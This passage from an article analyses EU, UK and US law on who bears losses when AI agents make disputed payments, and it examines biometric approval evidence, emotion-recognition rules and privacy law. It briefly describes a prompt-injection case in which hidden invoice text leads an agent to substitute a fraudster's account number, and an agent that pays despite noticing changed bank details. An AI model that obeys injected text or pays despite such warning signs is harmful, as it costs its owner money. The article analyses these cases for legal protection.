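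The most relevant change in the agreed text from the Council of the EU is that the bank must prove a disputed payment was "authorised", rather than "authenticated" as in PSD2. Under Article 55, even strong customer authentication is not necessarily enough to prove this. Before deciding against a customer, the bank must invite them to explain what happened, and it can't treat silence alone as proof that they authorized the payment.

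*PSR* (2024), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, objected that this makes authorization subjective. Parliament's earlier position had gone further, tying permission to the payer's intention and full knowledge of the amount, recipient and purpose. The agreed Articles 49 and 55 omit that definition. DIGITALEUROPE has a point, because a bank can check a fingerprint but not a customer's thoughts. Still, the bank chooses how to ask for approval, and a record of what the customer saw and pressed would be much better evidence than a pulse reading.

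Under Article 49, a payment is unauthorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. This should help victims of prompt injection. If hidden text in the invoice made the agent replace the supplier's account number with the fraudster's, the owner can argue that the fraudster modified the payment. If the invoice simply showed the false number and the agent accepted it, the loss is the same but the argument is weaker, because the agent made the payment it had set out to make.

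The Regulation also covers cases where the firm behind the agent is a licensed payment initiation provider, which starts payments from accounts its customers hold elsewhere. The bank may not check the consent that the owner gave to the firm. If a payment is unauthorized, the bank refunds the owner first, then recovers the money from the firm if the firm is liable. The firm has to prove that the owner authorized the payment, but only for its own part in the transaction. This is sensible because the firm designed the approval process and holds the records.

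Article 59 gives a full refund to consumers who make a payment because a fraudster posed as their bank, but it doesn't cover fraudsters posing as a supplier. Article 65 may be more useful to the owner. Under it, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it doesn't, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. An account name that doesn't match can't justify suspension by itself, but it might when combined with new bank details for an existing supplier.

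Like Brazil's central bank, EU lawmakers have turned to delays. When a customer raises a spending limit remotely, the bank must wait four hours before applying the increase, unless the customer has already changed or switched off the delay. Neither the delay nor the refund rules settle whether a payment made at knifepoint is authorized. Article 49 requires consent but does not define it as freely given, which leaves the question largely to national courts.

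### American rules on unauthorized transfers

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who pay electronically from their bank accounts. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated "without actual authority" and that brought the consumer no benefit. In court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorized. Consumers who promptly report a lost or stolen card or other access device usually lose no more than $50.

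The definition is hard to apply to AI agents because it assumes a "person" initiates each transfer, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. A bank could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer initiated the payment. It could also argue that the company running the agent initiated the payment, using access the consumer had supplied.

The second argument could be expensive for the consumer. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives another person, such as a family member or co-worker, an access device and authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. If this rule applied to agents, the consumer would be liable even for payments outside a signed mandate. For the invoice, the consumer's best argument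 is again hijacking, since a fraudster who takes control of the agent never had authority from anyone.

The commentary gives consumers more protection when force is involved. A withdrawal at a cash machine is unauthorized if someone forced the consumer to make it, even if the consumer entered the PIN. The same reasoning should cover an owner who presses "Pay" under threat, but the wording mentions only cash machines. A transfer is more clearly unauthorized if a robber holds a sleeping victim's phone to the victim's face and sends the money himself, because the victim didn't initiate it.

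Businesses have much less protection than consumers. Most of their bank transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order as the customer's even if nobody authorized it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster did not get in through the customer's own people or systems, but a company whose agent had been hijacked would find that hard to prove. So if a court accepted the wristband as a reasonable procedure, a small American firm could bear the whole loss, while a British consumer with the same log would have a good chance of a refund.

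### Electronic signatures and electronic agents

Both the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A heartbeat could be part of such a process if, for example, an owner read a contract on a screen and held a finger on their watch's ECG sensor to sign it. An owner who is reading a novel has no record in mind and so can't intend to sign one. LICET's "biometric signature" is therefore not an electronic signature under either law unless the system adds a step in which the user decides to sign.

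Under European law, an "advanced" electronic signature, which carries more weight than a basic one, requires signing data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. LICET's signature doesn't meet this requirement because the server holds the key.

The owner can still be bound by some of what the agent does without a signature. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, and such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. If the agent orders printer paper within its instructions, the owner will probably have to pay for it.

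This helps sellers who deal honestly with agents but does little for the fraudster with the forged invoice. Under UETA, a record or signature binds a person only if it was that person's act, and ordinary contract law still lets a victim of fraud undo a deal. UETA also lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. The rule was written for a human customer dealing with a seller's machine, so it fits poorly when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

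### When reading willingness counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates the inference itself. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data, which under the Act includes data that doesn't identify anyone. A system that infers willingness to pay from the wearer's pulse therefore fits the definition closely, as does one that infers fear to detect coercion, but a system that only checks whose heartbeat it is does not.

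The Act's introductory notes exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. LICET's blood-oxygen check is probably excluded too, but its comparison with the user's calm state looks like an inference about emotion. Pereira might reply that LICET is not an AI system, because it applies a fixed formula and a threshold, and the notes exclude software that only follows rules written by people. That defence is plausible for LICET but would not work for a product that used a trained neural network to recognise calm.

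Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose a bookkeeper in Lyon wears a wristband that her employer checks for stress before releasing payments to suppliers. The employer might call this a safety measure because it could reveal that someone was threatening her. But the European Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health. They exclude protecting property from theft or fraud, as well as general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines do not bind courts, but an employer who ignored them would risk a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

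The ban in Article 5 mentions emotions but not intentions, although the definition covers both. An employer could argue that a system that infers only willingness to pay is legal at work. The difference matters more for people with brain implants. Read literally, the definition covers a decoder that detects an attempt to squeeze a fist and treats it as a click, because the decoder infers an intention from biometric data. Banning someone from using such an implant at work would be absurd, and the narrower wording of Article 5 makes that reading of the ban unlikely.

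Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk". From 2 December 2027, its makers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026. Companies that use such systems must already tell people, which would make it hard to read a customer's willingness secretly.

### Heartbeats, health records and brain data

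A log detailed enough to settle a dispute may reveal a great deal about the user. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs, but notes that these records can expose spending habits and financial vulnerability. Bodily readings add medical information. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so LICET's tests for opioids and low blood oxygen would be covered even if the server never used the heartbeat to recognise anyone.

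The GDPR also gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Deleting an entry from LICET's ledger would break the chain, and the entries record a coercion risk. A company may keep data it needs for a legal claim, but that would not obviously justify a lasting record of every day a customer seemed frightened. Storing the readings separately, and only their hashes in the ledger, would reduce the problem.

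In the United States, legal protection for biometric data depends on the state and the type of data. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a private company collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the eye, hand or face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. The list includes the face, palm and voice checks that Vouched sells, but not heartbeats. The law also exempts many financial institutions, so a bank and an AI agent company could face different rules for the same scan.

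Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado protects it only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so recordings that serve only to decode a "yes" might fall outside the law. California's law has no such condition but excludes information inferred from non-neural data. It clearly covers a brain implant's recordings. Skin conductance reflects the activity of nerves that control sweating, but the law probably doesn't cover it because the sensor measures the skin.

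### Should anyone be unable to deny an approval?

Benjamin and colleagues want BIND to provide "non-repudiable" proof that a user delegated authority, and they describe biometric signals as "irrefutable evidence of user presence". Their threat model includes altered tokens, false identities and tokens reused for another task, and they expect all three to lead users to deny what they approved. It does not include users who were threatened or who misunderstood the task.

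Honest businesses have good reason to want such proof. A hotel that has held a room for a customer's agent loses money if the customer falsely claims that somebody else booked it. Zagarella designed Verified Human Root for "liability-bearing deployments". Each record of an action can include a reference to the biometric check, a hash of it and whether it was valid at the time. The hotel could show years later that the booking was linked to a verified person, but only an authorized body could learn that person's name. The same evidence can protect customers, because a thief who books a room with a stolen password would have no matching record.

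How much a match proves depends on what the customer denies. Suppose 100 customers dispute payments, of whom 20 are lying and 80 are victims of impostors. If an impostor passes the biometric check once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the disputes with a match come from liars. Now suppose that 20 are lying, 10 are victims of impostors and 70 have agents that paid without their knowledge while they wore the band. The check removes almost all the impostor cases but none of the 70, so the chance that a customer with a match is lying is

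$$\frac{20}{20+70+0.001}\approx 22\%$$

A biometric match is strong evidence against a customer's claim that someone else made a transaction, but almost no evidence against a claim that they never agreed to it. A bank that confuses the two claims will disbelieve many honest customers. It will also disbelieve customers who were coerced, since their matches are genuine.

In the 1990s, British banks insisted that their cash machines were secure. John Munden, a police constable, complained to the Halifax building society about six withdrawals, totalling 460 pounds, that he said he had not made. The Halifax trusted its records, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax had refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems. Biometrics would make a complaint like his harder to believe, because people can more easily imagine somebody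 stealing a PIN than copying a customer's heartbeat.

Schrock's rules for evidence require a system to report whether a signature is mathematically valid separately from whether it trusts the issuer, so it would not accept a valid proof from an unknown server. The rules also allow signed evidence that a person refused an action. Someone who searches for an approval and finds none can sign a statement of where and when they looked, which is evidence of that search but does not prove that no approval exists anywhere.

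For the 4,800-pound invoice, such a statement could record that the owner's phone held no request for this payment or reply to one. Together with a log showing that the agent noticed the new bank details and paid anyway, it would be good evidence for the owner. But the companies that run the agent, the wallet and the wristband would hold most of these records, and Ashfords warns that each may describe itself as a mere technical intermediary. Their contracts should therefore name the company that must preserve the records and give the customer a copy, including the parts that help the customer's case.
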